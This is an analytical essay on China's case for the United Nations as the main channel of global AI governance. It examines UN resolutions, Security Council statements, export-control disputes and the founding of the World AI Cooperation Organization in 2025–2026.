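The first premise is true of some effects. If someone uses AI to design a virus, the resulting epidemic will spread to other countries. But if a city's AI system wrongly refuses someone a parking permit, other countries don't need a say in it. The argument therefore supports UN rules on a limited set of dangers. China seems to accept this, since the Shanghai Declaration encourages each country to write laws that suit its own conditions.

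The second premise has support well beyond China. On 23 November 2026 Barbados and the UN held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, told the summit that a country that can't understand and regulate AI systems can't protect its people, according to Xinhua's Chinese report. Barbados has almost no influence over how the leading companies build their models, but its people will use those models.

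The Foreign Ministry's Initiative calls for "consensus-based decision-making", which in practice lets any determined government block a rule. A person could accept that Barbados should have a say and still object to letting one government stop the other 192.

The third premise holds for the UN's membership but not for participation in it. Sun called the UN the "most universal, representative and authoritative" international organisation, but being universal doesn't make it authoritative. Jiang and Jiang admit that the UN needs the cooperation of its richest and most technically advanced members, and the United States openly rejects UN governance of AI. If the American government ignored UN rules, they might not constrain several of the most important companies.

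"Political system" is an important part of the fourth premise. The Initiative says that countries have equal rights to AI "regardless of their size, strength, or social system". Under this wording, a one-party state has the same standing as a democracy, and a group of democracies can't claim that the way they choose their governments gives them a special right to set the rules. Ma's 2025 version listed size, strength and wealth but not social system, so it was easier for democracies to accept.

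Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion follows only if the UN can make good rules in time.

### Whether the UN can act in time

The Global Dialogue held its first full session 22 months after governments agreed to create it, and its co-chairs will not look for "common understandings" until 2027. AI capabilities can advance faster than that. Moonshot more than doubled its best open model's score on a hacking test in three months.

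UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned the Security Council on 24 November 2026 that AI is changing economies, societies and security faster than institutions can adapt, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

Jiang and Jiang, who support the main channel, give three reasons why the UN struggles:

- Responsibility for AI is scattered across the organisation, with overlapping duties and no single department in charge. A UN count published in July 2025 found 729 AI projects in 53 UN bodies.
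- Most of the UN's tools are guidelines and voluntary promises, so it is unclear whether anyone carries them out.
- Members with very different interests can agree only if they avoid sensitive subjects, such as military AI.

Jiang and Jiang write that small groups of countries started earlier than the United Nations, coordinate better and have more similar interests and ideas. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, adopted its AI principles in 2019. The European Union wrote a comprehensive AI law and hopes companies will apply its rules elsewhere too.

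Jiang and Jiang answer that the UN can still do things that smaller groups can't: find a minimum that everyone accepts, keep different sets of rules compatible and make sure developing countries take part. They also point out that its voluntary texts have practical effects. Colombia's Constitutional Court cited the AI ethics recommendation of UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, when it ruled on how courts may use generative AI. Nearly a hundred countries have completed, started or planned a UNESCO assessment of how ready they are for AI.

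These effects are real, but they are mostly on governments that use AI rather than on the companies that build the most capable systems. The scholars' example of binding law, the UN convention against cybercrime, does little to show that the UN can make such law quickly. The General Assembly adopted the convention in December 2024, five years after deciding to start work on it.

The objection about speed is strong for dangers that new models might create within months, but weaker for slower work such as agreeing on terms and test methods. A sensible compromise would let a few governments draft a rule quickly and then bring it to the UN, much as the G20 took up the OECD's principles. This would fit Jiang and Jiang's definition of a main channel. It would fit less well with China's official dislike of small circles, because the first draft would probably have to come from a small group rather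 than all 193 members.

In the same speech, Guterres asked for common baselines for the most advanced AI systems, common ways to evaluate and verify their risks, and eventually a framework with "credible and independent oversight". Chinese officials have praised his earlier initiatives, and the Action Plan supports testing AI and sharing information about threats. Independent oversight goes further, because outsiders would have to check what Chinese companies and agencies do. A Chinese proposal for such checks would show that China wants the UN to have some power as the main channel for AI governance.

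### States, people and scrutiny

Each state has one vote in the General Assembly regardless of its population, which can give people very unequal representation. India has more than 1.4 billion people and Tuvalu has about 10,000, so a voter in Tuvalu has over 100,000 times as much weight as one in India, if governments represent their voters at all. Many governments never face a free election, so their votes may be poor evidence of what their people want.

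A defender of the UN can reply that the alternatives are worse. In a group of seven or ten rich countries, most of humanity has no vote. Weighting votes by population would give China and India enormous power, which small states would never accept. The UN's AI texts also don't bind governments, so an unfair voting system does limited damage. It would matter far more if the UN began to make binding rules.

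In the Initiative, the Foreign Ministry asks companies and governments that supply AI to obey the laws of the receiving country, and opposes using AI to interfere in other countries' "social systems and social order". Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło argue that this language of sovereignty, together with vague ideals such as fairness, limits outside scrutiny and leaves China free to do what it likes at home. They call the resulting model multilateral in form but state-centred in substance.

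Sovereignty has two meanings here. The first is a right to regulate, which protects people from powerful foreign suppliers. Kenya, for example, may require an American or Chinese company to follow Kenyan law when it sells a chatbot there. Most governments want this right, and small ones need it most. The second is immunity from criticism, which can leave people unprotected from their own government. If Kenya's government used the chatbot to track journalists, it could tell foreigners that this was an internal matter.

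The Chinese texts don't separate the two, which matters for safety as well as for human rights. If every country agreed not to train a certain kind of dangerous model, someone would have to check data centres in China, the United States and elsewhere. A government that treated inspections as interference could sign the agreement and break it in secret. China says it wants AI kept under human control everywhere, and a strict rule of sovereignty would make that harder.

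Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło think the vagueness is deliberate. The texts alone can't prove this, because UN diplomats from every country use broad terms to win wide support. But vague terms suit any government that dislikes scrutiny, whether or not it chose them for that reason.

### China as a leading AI power

Chinese officials speak up for countries that lack AI, although China is one of the two countries that have the most. In September 2026 Fu warned that AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people, according to Xinhua. A month earlier, Sun spoke of helping "other Global South countries", which places China among the developing ones. However, analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence expect China and the United States to approach parity and think that China could lead in large language models by 2030, according to InternetUA's *9 країн підписали угоду про захист технологій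 ШІ від Китаю* (2026).

Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło ask whether China prefers the UN because it is inclusive or because China does well there. Developing countries, many of which have close ties with China, hold most of the votes in the General Assembly. They also suggest that Chinese help with AI infrastructure could tie other countries to China technologically and politically for a long time.

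Xi's Shanghai speech shows how closely the offer of help and the call for shared rules go together. Xi wanted AI to respect the distinctness of each country's culture and warned against "new historical injustice", meaning that poorer countries might miss this technology as they had missed earlier ones. Then Xi promised that over five years China would:

- offer developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses
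- build centres for applying AI with six regional groups, including the African Union and the Arab League
- help 30 countries use MAZU, an AI system that gives early warning of dangerous weather

These offers are useful but modest. 5,000 places spread over roughly 130 developing countries come to about eight people per country per year.

Even if China is acting out of self-interest, it can still be right that people in Barbados deserve a say in AI governance. If anything, a leading AI power gives up more than a weak one when it accepts equal rules, provided that the rules restrict it. But equal rights, open source and training courses place little burden on Chinese AI companies and may win them customers. China's commitment to equality would be easier to believe if it supported a UN rule that its leading companies disliked.

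### The equal right to develop AI

Chinese officials also use equality to argue against export controls. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. AI is a common asset of humanity and important for development.
2. Every state has an equal right to develop and use it.
3. Cutting off a country's supply of chips, software or services prevents it from using that right.
4. So governments shouldn't do this, and they can't justify it by stretching the meaning of national security.

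Officials have recently said that the right also covers buying AI. Jia Guide, China's ambassador in Geneva, defined digital sovereignty in July 2026 as the right to choose AI products "without being coerced into taking sides", according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Ambassador Jia Guide Delivers Remarks on “Bridging AI Divides”* (2026). Fu repeated this at the Security Council in September, adding that countries should choose according to their needs and the laws of the market. The right would most obviously benefit a country that wanted to buy Chinese AI against American wishes.

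The third step is the weakest because an equal right to develop AI could mean either that nobody may stop a country from building it or that other countries must sell it what it needs. The United States' refusal to sell chips to Chinese engineers conflicts only with the second meaning, since it doesn't stop them from designing their own.

China's argument is stronger when one government puts pressure on suppliers in another country. ASML, a Dutch company, makes the most advanced chip-making machines. If Washington persuades the Dutch government to stop ASML from selling to China, it is interfering in trade between two other parties, which is closer to the obstruction that the Initiative opposes. The Dutch government might still have its own reasons to agree.

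### When a security reason goes too far

"Overstretching" (泛化) national security means treating things as threats to it when they aren't. Ma discussed this under the heading of international law, alongside a warning that AI must not become an "instrument of hegemony". In Shanghai, Xi also objected to governments that put their own country's security above other countries' security.

The latest dispute began on 15 November 2026, when the American State Department announced the San Francisco Declaration. Guancha's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026) reports that the United States had signed it with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. The signatories want to protect the supply chains behind AI and depend less on any single source. InternetUA adds that they promised to better protect technology that could give other states a military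 or intelligence advantage if obtained illegally.

Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning replied the next day that countries shouldn't draw ideological lines or form "closed and exclusive small circles" in AI, according to Yicai's Chinese report. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), in the state-run Science and Technology Daily, goes further and accuses the signatories of "politicizing and blockading the AI supply chain" in the name of security.

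"Blockading" is an exaggeration. Guancha, a Chinese news site unfriendly to Washington, notes that the signatories have no common list of controlled technologies and no binding joint limits on exports to China. The charge of ideology doesn't fit well either, because the group includes two Gulf monarchies as well as democracies.

The charge of overstretching has more substance. The signatories define sensitive technology to include raw materials and components, and critical infrastructure to include ports, transport and energy systems, which makes it hard to say what falls outside AI security. According to Guancha, even some EU members worry that the American rules are too broad.

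Controls on chips might still make AI safer. Training the most capable models takes large numbers of advanced chips, and officials can count chips far more easily than they can track software. Limiting who gets chips could slow a dangerous race or keep powerful models away from developers with weak safeguards. Kimi K3 gives some support to this argument because it did not refuse the British and American hacking tests.

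China can reply that chip controls are based on nationality instead of safety, because a careless laboratory in a friendly country can buy the best chips that a careful Chinese one can't. The controls also encourage China to make its own chips, which would leave other governments with less influence over how it uses them. If leaders in Beijing see the controls as an attempt to hold China back, they may become less willing to agree on shared safety rules. How much these points matter depends on whether the controls delay Chinese developers, and by how long.

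China's own draft export controls would ban exports of AI technology that generates malware, so China accepts that security can justify limiting trade in AI. It disagrees with Washington about which limits are justified.

Three questions would help to tell a reasonable control from an overstretched one:

- Does it cover something directly dangerous, such as a tool for writing malware, or something with thousands of uses, such as a chip?
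- Does it depend on what the buyer has done, or only on where the buyer is?
- Could the buyer get it lifted by meeting a published safety standard?

China's draft does well on the first question, but the American chip controls do badly. On the second and third questions, the controls look more like a policy for keeping ahead than one for preventing accidents. An American official could answer that some threats do depend on the country, because a government can order its companies to hand over technology to the army. Chinese officials haven't proposed a test based on questions like these. Without one, any government can justify its own controls as security while accusing others of overstretching the concept, and the white paper on national security shows that China's idea of security is very broad.

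## What China has done inside the United Nations

China has put effort into UN resolutions and UN bodies on AI, and it trains officials from developing countries. This record supports its claim to want the UN as the main channel for AI governance. But in its main statements and texts there, China has not proposed letting a UN body restrain a company or a government, and its speeches to the Security Council have become less specific about safety since 2023.

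### The resolution on capacity-building

China led the work on resolution 78/311, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence*, which the UN General Assembly adopted on 1 July 2024. The resolution is about helping developing countries to use and build AI. In it, the Assembly encourages governments, especially in developed countries, to share knowledge, train people, give technical assistance and set up joint research laboratories. It also calls for wider access to digital infrastructure and more attention to different languages in the data that train language models.

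The Assembly attached no money or targets to any of this. The only task with a date is a report from the Secretary-General on the difficulties developing countries face, which his staff had to write "within existing resources". The Assembly says governments should transfer technology "on mutually agreed terms", so a company can refuse to share its technology.

The resolution explicitly excludes military AI. It also contains nothing on keeping AI under human control or on what to do about a dangerous model. It mentions risks only in general terms, such as those from systems without adequate safeguards.

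The resolution doesn't make the UN the main channel for governing AI. *China and U.S. agree on something as Washington supports Beijing-sponsored UN resolution* (Lederer, 2024) reports that China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, said China wanted to highlight the UN's central role in AI governance. But in the adopted text, the Assembly supports a "central and coordinating role" for the UN in international development cooperation, a different and much less controversial subject. On AI itself, it recognises only that the UN has an important role in capacity-building.

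China and 27 other countries, including Cuba, Indonesia, Iran, Nigeria, Pakistan and Zambia, submitted the draft in June 2024. No Western country was among them. The United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan signed on later, and the total passed 140, according to the UN General Assembly's list of sponsors, which does not include India. The Assembly then adopted the resolution without a vote, according to its record.

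American support for China's resolution was partly reciprocal. In March 2024 the United States had led the first General Assembly resolution on AI, and China was among its 123 co-sponsors. China's resolution used the American phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI instead of "safe, reliable and controllable", the phrase Chinese officials usually use. Fu called the two resolutions complementary and thanked the United States for its "positive role".

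China and the United States still disagreed about what the resolution meant. It calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. On the day it was adopted, Fu said that American plans to restrict investment in Chinese AI and chips did not foster such an environment, and asked Washington to lift its sanctions. The United States had sponsored the resolution while preparing those restrictions. The resolution won wide support partly because it let each government continue its existing policies.

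### What China has delivered

China followed the resolution with its AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All in September 2024. A year later, Deputy Foreign Minister Ma said the plan had "extensively empowered" health care, drug research, farming, education and disaster warning, but gave no figures.

China and Zambia lead the Group of Friends on AI capacity-building. According to *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong* (Fu, 2026), in about two years the group had held four open meetings and three workshops in China, which together brought in nearly 200 representatives of member states. China was then preparing another workshop with the UN's economic and social department, for countries in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region.

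That is a small programme for roughly 130 developing countries. The participants represented governments, so most of them probably learned about AI policy and saw Chinese projects rather than training as engineers. China also provides assistance outside the Group, since Ma mentioned other training courses.

China's promises have grown faster than these results:

| Date | Promise | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
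| September 2025 | 200 capacity-building programmes on AI and the digital economy | None given |
| July 2026 | 5,000 training places | Five years |
| July 2026 | Application centres with six regional groups | Five years |
| July 2026 | The MAZU weather-warning system in 30 countries | Five years |

Ma promised the 200 programmes in a Security Council debate, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript. Xi made the other three promises in Shanghai. The 5,000 places over five years come to 1,000 a year, about ten times the rate at which the Group of Friends has brought people together. But the promises may overlap. If the programmes averaged 25 people each, 200 of them would supply 5,000 places, and China could count the same courses towards both totals.

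Developing countries may need computing power more than training. Moses Jeres of Zambia's UN mission told a Chinese briefing in July 2026 that most African countries were held back by a lack of computing power, not of ambition or talent, according to China Daily. Algeria's foreign minister told the Security Council in 2025 that Africa has 18% of the world's people but only 1% of its capacity to store and process data. China had made commitments in Shanghai on access to computing infrastructure, which Jeres welcomed, so Chinese officials are aware of the problem.

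Some Chinese scholars make a similar criticism. In *全球人工智能治理趋势*, a Fudan University report on trends in AI governance, Yao (姚) and colleagues (2026) write that effective cooperation requires more than buying equipment, connecting to platforms or short-term training. They want long-term work on local computing, data management, models for neglected languages and tools for testing safety. The Group's three workshops are the kind of help they consider insufficient on its own.

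Chinese technology also reaches developing countries outside the UN. Yao and colleagues present Skyvast Cloud, a Malaysian company that runs AI infrastructure on Chinese chips and DeepSeek's open model, as part of Malaysia's effort to build its own AI. This infrastructure probably gives Malaysia more practical capability than any workshop could, although it also makes the country depend on Chinese suppliers for parts and updates. If China delivers most of its help this way, it uses the UN mainly to announce capacity-building.

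### Negotiating the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations on the UN's two AI bodies, which ended with the General Assembly's August 2025 resolution. China's position in those talks is visible mainly through the Group of 77, a large bloc of developing countries that often issues joint statements with China.

Iraq spoke for the Group of 77 and China at the adoption. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, Iraq stressed sovereignty, equity and transparency, and called for strong capacity-building and meaningful participation by developing countries. Iraq also said the bloc had shown "considerable flexibility" in the talks, which suggests that it didn't get everything it wanted. The European Union, by contrast, wanted the Panel to be scientifically independent and the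 Dialogue to include companies, researchers and civil society groups.

Both sides got much of what they asked for. One got a co-chair from a developing country, and the other got independent experts and a Dialogue open to outside groups.

Excluding military AI and barring the Panel from making recommendations suit any government that dislikes outside scrutiny, including China's, but the statements at the adoption don't show who asked for these limits. Iraq's statement is also only a rough guide to China's own aims, because it had to be acceptable to well over a hundred governments.

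The United States could have demanded a vote on the AI resolution but let it pass without one. At the same meeting, it demanded a vote on cooperation between the UN and a group of former Soviet states, and cast the only vote against.

Six months later, in February 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres's list of 40 Panel members came before the Assembly. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital technology office had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, according to his *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*.

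The American representative asked for a recorded vote and called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, and only Paraguay joined the United States in opposing it. China voted in favour, as did Russia and America's allies in Europe and Asia, Newsday reports.

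China supported the Panel, a new UN body, when the United States tried to discredit it. This is some of the best evidence that China means what it says about the UN. But the vote was easy for China, because the Panel can't inspect anyone and opposing it would have annoyed the developing countries whose support China seeks.

China's representative urged the Panel's new members to treat capacity-building as a "core issue" and to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development. Britain asked them to agree on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures. China's request was within the Panel's mandate, which covers opportunities as well as risks. But the UN's summary of the meeting includes no request from China on dangerous capabilities or loss of control, which Chinese officials elsewhere call a bottom line.

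The experts' preliminary report of July 2026 covered China's core issue and also the difficulty of acting on risks in time. Yao and colleagues expect a more detailed report before the Dialogue's New York session in 2027. They consider the two new bodies proof that the UN has consolidated its position as the main channel. More of the discussion does now happen there, but their claim is less convincing as a description of power, because the country with the leading AI companies rejects both bodies.

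### The first Global Dialogue

Guterres opened the Dialogue in Geneva on 6 July 2026 with four priorities: safety, human rights, capacity and transparency. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026) reports his warning that AI was advancing "at runaway speed".

China's ambassador, Jia Guide, focused on AI capacity-building. Jia asked governments to start from universal benefit and inclusiveness, presented China as a pioneer of such work and invited them to the Shanghai conference later that month. Xinhua's account, *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue*, mentions safety only in a list of adjectives, saying the digital future should be inclusive, open, sustainable, just, secure and reliable. It doesn't mention human rights or transparency.

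Jia was speaking on the theme "Bridging AI Divides", so a focus on development is unsurprising, and one short news report is weak evidence of what a delegation did over two days. Still, that focus fits with China's request to the Panel. Both times, China had a new audience of governments and experts and chose to talk about access to AI.

The session ended on 7 July with a call for an "inclusive, beneficial, and collaborative" system of global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). Almost anyone, including Chinese officials, could accept that wording.

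### Four statements to the Security Council

China has raised AI in the Security Council since 2021, when it organised an informal meeting there on emerging technologies. The emphasis of its statements has changed since 2023. Zhang Jun, then ambassador, gave five principles in July 2023: ethics first, safety and controllability, fairness, openness, and peaceful use. Ma spoke in September 2025, and Fu spoke in September and November 2026.

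| | Zhang, July 2023 | Ma, September 2025 | Fu, September 2026 | Fu, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | A "stop button" at critical moments | AI stays under human control | People make the final decision in military uses | AI always stays under human control |
| Safeguards | Testing throughout a system's life, early warning | Ethical norms, accountability | Regulation, emergency response, cooperation across borders | Preventing abuse and malicious use |
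| Companies | Leading firms should avoid developing dangerous technologies | Clear responsibilities for those involved | Not reported | Not reported |
| Complaint | "A certain developed country" seeks hegemony | Decoupling and overstretched national security | "Small circles" that force countries to take sides | Overstretched national security and rival blocs |
| UN's role | Central and coordinating | Central | Main channel | Main channel for governing technology |

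Fu's columns use Xinhua's summaries of his September and November speeches, so he may have said more. Ma's column uses the automatic transcript. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' summary, *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025), has "main channel" where the transcript has "central role", so the two phrases may translate the same Chinese words.

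Zhang's statement is the most demanding of the four. Zhang wanted leading technology companies to "avoid developing or using risky technologies that may have serious negative consequences". Taken literally, this makes safety a condition of development, because a company would have to give up a dangerous technology instead of adding safeguards to it. Zhang didn't propose a way to identify such technologies or anyone to enforce the restriction, and closed by promising that China would "continue to prioritize development".

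The later statements omit the demand on leading companies, possibly because it would now apply to Chinese firms. In 2023 most leading AI developers were American. By March 2026 the best American model was only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one, according to Stanford University figures that Yao and colleagues cite. But the speeches are short and respond to different debates, which could also explain the omission. Chinese experts have also put far more technical detail into the AI Safety Governance Framework since 2023, which may have made the demand seem unnecessary at the UN.

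Ma also repeated only part of the premise clause in the Global AI Governance Initiative, keeping respect for people's rights but leaving out the safety of society. The ministry's summary does include safety, as a "bottom line" that countries must observe. This further supports reading safety as a minimum that any balance must meet.

China has consistently described safety as a minimum requirement. Zhang called it the bottom line in 2023, and Fu called safety and controllability a bottom-line requirement in November 2026. English readers could easily have missed the 2026 requirement, because *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026), Xinhua's shorter English report, leaves out both the bottom line and human control but keeps the passages on sovereignty and technological barriers.

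Fu also said in November that new technology leaves much less time to gather information and decide, and that governments should therefore show restraint and leave enough room for diplomacy. This is a practical concern about AI in a crisis that the United States could share.

China is more favourable than Russia to the Security Council's involvement in AI. Ma called the Council's role in managing AI's risks "indispensable", while the Russian representative doubted that it should discuss AI as a general subject. The Council is the only UN body that can bind every member, but China has mainly asked it to study AI in conflicts, explore uses for AI in peacekeeping and encourage a joint response to terrorists who misuse it.

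### Guterres's call for a framework within a year

At the close of the summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, Guterres asked governments to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also wanted independent ways to evaluate powerful systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses.

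In September, Guterres argued that voluntary restraint was not enough. In Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he warns that pauses won't solve the problem if they are "isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied". A company that stops alone loses ground to its rivals. The rivals have no reason to follow if they can't check that it has stopped, a problem that oversight would address.

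Fu spoke in the Security Council the day after the Barbados summit, in a debate at which Guterres repeated the call for a framework. This is how their positions compare:

- **The framework.** Both want one. Fu said it should rest on broad consensus.
- **The deadline.** Guterres wants the framework within a year. Fu gave no date in November, though in September he had wanted one "at an early date" (早日).
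- **Oversight.** Guterres wants it to be independent. The reports of Fu's speech don't mention oversight.
- **Companies.** Guterres told the Council that AI developers must be accountable, like the makers of aircraft and medicines. Fu spoke about the duties of states.

Xinhua's reports do not show Fu accepting or rejecting the proposal. Diplomats often prepare such speeches in advance, so he may have had no time to respond. China may also have replied elsewhere or in private. His speech shows that China already agrees with the easier half of the proposal.

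The November 2027 deadline is difficult but not absurd, because the General Assembly's review of the Global Digital Compact already gives governments an occasion to adopt a framework at about the right time. Requiring broad consensus is a bigger obstacle. In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, told the Council that his government would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI. If consensus has to include the United States, a framework with real oversight is unlikely by the deadline, and China can support the idea without much risk of being bound by it.

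As a smaller step, China could immediately endorse an international initiative to keep the most advanced models under human control. Mia Mottley of Barbados said that summit participants had urged support for such an initiative, and Xi and Fu have both used almost the same words about human control. China's reaction to any detailed text would show what it thinks human control requires.

### Limits, inspection and enforcement

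None of China's four Council statements, in the versions above, proposes inspections, penalties or a binding limit on AI development, and neither does Resolution 78/311. Weapons are negotiated separately, but for civilian AI, China is still requesting only voluntary measures at the UN.

International control of AI could involve several steps, each more intrusive than the last:

1. Governments share information about threats and accidents.
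2. They agree on common tests.
3. They let outsiders test models or visit data centres.
4. They authorise somebody to stop or punish a developer that breaks a rule.

China's 2025 Action Plan and Fu's September call for emergency response and cross-border cooperation are both near the beginning of the list, and Chinese officials stop short of the step that gives outsiders access.

Other governments have gone further, including some with almost no AI industry. In the Council debate of September 2025, Panama called for an international regulatory framework, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. Panama also wanted international standards to ensure independent audits of AI systems, according to the transcript. The comparison is a little unfair, because Panama has little to lose from an audit, while China would have to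 open up some of its most valuable companies. But Panama's request shows that a government can ask for independent checks at the UN without breaking any diplomatic rule.

Yao and colleagues come closer to proposing a limit than any official statement does. They propose that countries jointly define "intolerable" risks, including highly autonomous systems that escape control and AI attacks on power grids or banks. They would deter these risks with clear red lines, better ways to trace who is responsible, and rules on liability. They also want the UN to promote a widely accepted code of conduct on AI safety. These scholars' proposals don't commit the government, but their appearance at a forum of the Shanghai conference suggests that red lines are an acceptable subject for discussion in China.

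Fu's answer to a question about regulation on 31 July 2026 hinted at the official view. "If you have too much regulation, then you stifle innovation," he said, and added that giving companies free rein could expose societies to AI's inherent dangers. His answer applied the familiar balance between development and safety to international rules.

The United States hasn't proposed inspections at the UN either, and it rejects governing AI there at all. But China argues for a larger UN role, so its failure to propose inspections needs more explanation. It could offer to accept inspections if the United States accepted them too. The United States would very probably refuse, so China would risk little by making the offer and would embarrass its main rival. None of these statements contains such an offer, which suggests that China may object to the principle of inspections, because a later American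 government might accept and China would then have to let foreign inspectors in.

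## The World AI Cooperation Organization

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, Premier Li Qiang presented the Global AI Governance Action Plan, which supports the UN as the main channel for AI governance. In the same speech he proposed an intergovernmental body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with its headquarters in Shanghai. China has since founded WAICO outside the UN, so it now has to explain why it needs its own organisation if it wants the UN to lead.

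### From proposal to agreement

For almost a year no government publicly joined. On 17 June 2026 Chinese officials said that they were speeding up the preparations. They did so at a press conference on a government white paper about global governance, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). After that WAICO took shape quickly:

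- **16 July 2026.** Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, the day before Xi's speech there. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended.
- **30 and 31 July.** Eight more countries signed: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. They appear in Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).
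- **6 November.** China's legislature ratified the agreement, the first to do so.
- **9 November.** The spokesperson Guo Jiakun put the number of founding members at 38, as Xinhua reported.
- **18 November.** Russia published a decree accepting the agreement.

WAICO went from proposal to signing in ten days less than a year. The UN took almost twice as long to get the Global Dialogue to its first full session. But the Dialogue has now met, while WAICO was still getting started in November, when Guo said that China would work towards the organization's "实体化运行", roughly "operation as a real body".

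Signing a treaty usually shows only that a government intends to join, and the government becomes bound when it ratifies or accepts the treaty. Chinese officials call all 38 signatories founding members, but China and Russia are the only two reported to have ratified or accepted the treaty by late November.

Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin signed the Russian decree, which requires Russia's foreign ministry to notify the Chinese government, according to the Russian broadcaster Vesti's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026). This suggests that China keeps the official record of who has joined WAICO, a job the UN Secretary-General does for many worldwide treaties. The job is clerical and gives China no power over the members, but it is one more sign that WAICO is separate from the UN.

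### Who has joined

The 29 first signatories were China, Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African countries and twelve other Asian countries, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The United States was not among them, and the only European signatories were Russia, Belarus and Serbia.

Several members depend on China or have poor relations with Washington, but Indonesia and Brazil are large democracies that deal with both sides. Kazakhstan has been especially keen. Its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said in Shanghai that WAICO could become a leading institution in shaping AI's future, and offered to host a regional office for Central Asia, according to an AI-generated digest from the Chinese business outlet Caixin Global (2026).

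The 38 members are about a fifth of the UN's 193. Many other governments had a convenient opportunity to sign at the Shanghai conference, which drew official representatives of 102 countries and international organisations, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). Some may have needed more time, like the eight that signed two weeks later.

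### What the agreement settles

*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), a short account by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. WAICO is meant to promote cooperation and global governance on AI, and to keep AI's development "beneficial, safe and fair".

The RCC is a body for cooperation on communications among post-Soviet states, six of which have joined WAICO. Its *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) describes WAICO in more practical terms, listing its main functions as harmonising technical standards, making sure AI systems work together, and supporting open-source software. In November, Guo instead emphasised practical cooperation with the Global South and capacity-building.

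None of these accounts explains the rules that will decide who controls the organisation. Four of them matter most:

- **Voting.** If each member has one vote, China has one out of 38 and can lose. If members decide by consensus, China can block anything, but so can Togo. If votes depend on how much a member pays, China would probably dominate.
- **Budget.** A host that pays most of the bills has influence under any voting rule, because the others know that it could stop paying.
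- **Secretariat.** The staff draft the documents and choose the experts, so it matters whether the members elect the head or China appoints one.
- **Entry into force.** If the agreement takes effect after only a few ratifications, the first members can write the detailed procedures before the rest arrive.

Suppose that WAICO gives each member one vote, but China provides 80% of the money and most of the staff. Members would have the same formal equality as in the UN General Assembly, but a small member that wanted to criticise a Chinese model would have to ask Chinese-funded officials to write the report. A shared budget and an elected secretariat would be better evidence of equality than the agreement's statement of purpose.

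The official accounts also don't mention any power to inspect companies, test models or punish a member. WAICO's aims include safety, but nothing published about its functions suggests that it could stop anyone from building an unsafe system.

### Whether it fits with the UN as the main channel

Chinese officials answer that WAICO follows the UN Charter and opens AI governance to more countries. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) presents it as a way to practise multilateralism and respond to the Global South. This implies that WAICO supplements the UN, although the ministry's account of the signing doesn't use that word or describe any formal link between the two.

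By promising to respect the UN Charter, WAICO tells other governments how it means to behave, but the promise by itself doesn't make WAICO part of the UN or answerable to the General Assembly. The members of NATO, the Western military alliance, also reaffirm the Charter's purposes and principles in their founding treaty, and NATO is not part of the UN.

A better argument for the official view is that the UN, as the main channel, would connect other rule-making bodies, and WAICO could be one of them. China would be inconsistent only if it wanted the UN to be the only channel, or if WAICO took over the UN's work.

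Guterres gave WAICO some support, calling it a "natural development" of China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). But in the Initiative, China wanted any such institution to be discussed within the UN framework. If WAICO grew out of the Initiative, it did not keep that link to the UN, and Chinese officials haven't explained why.

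Guterres also said in Shanghai that a handful of countries or companies can't govern AI and that "every nation needs a seat at the table". Any country can apparently join WAICO, because Guo said that China welcomes more members. This openness is the main difference between WAICO and what Chinese officials call "small circles". So far, though, four-fifths of the UN's members haven't joined, and if WAICO's members make rules before they do, they will have to accept those rules when they join.

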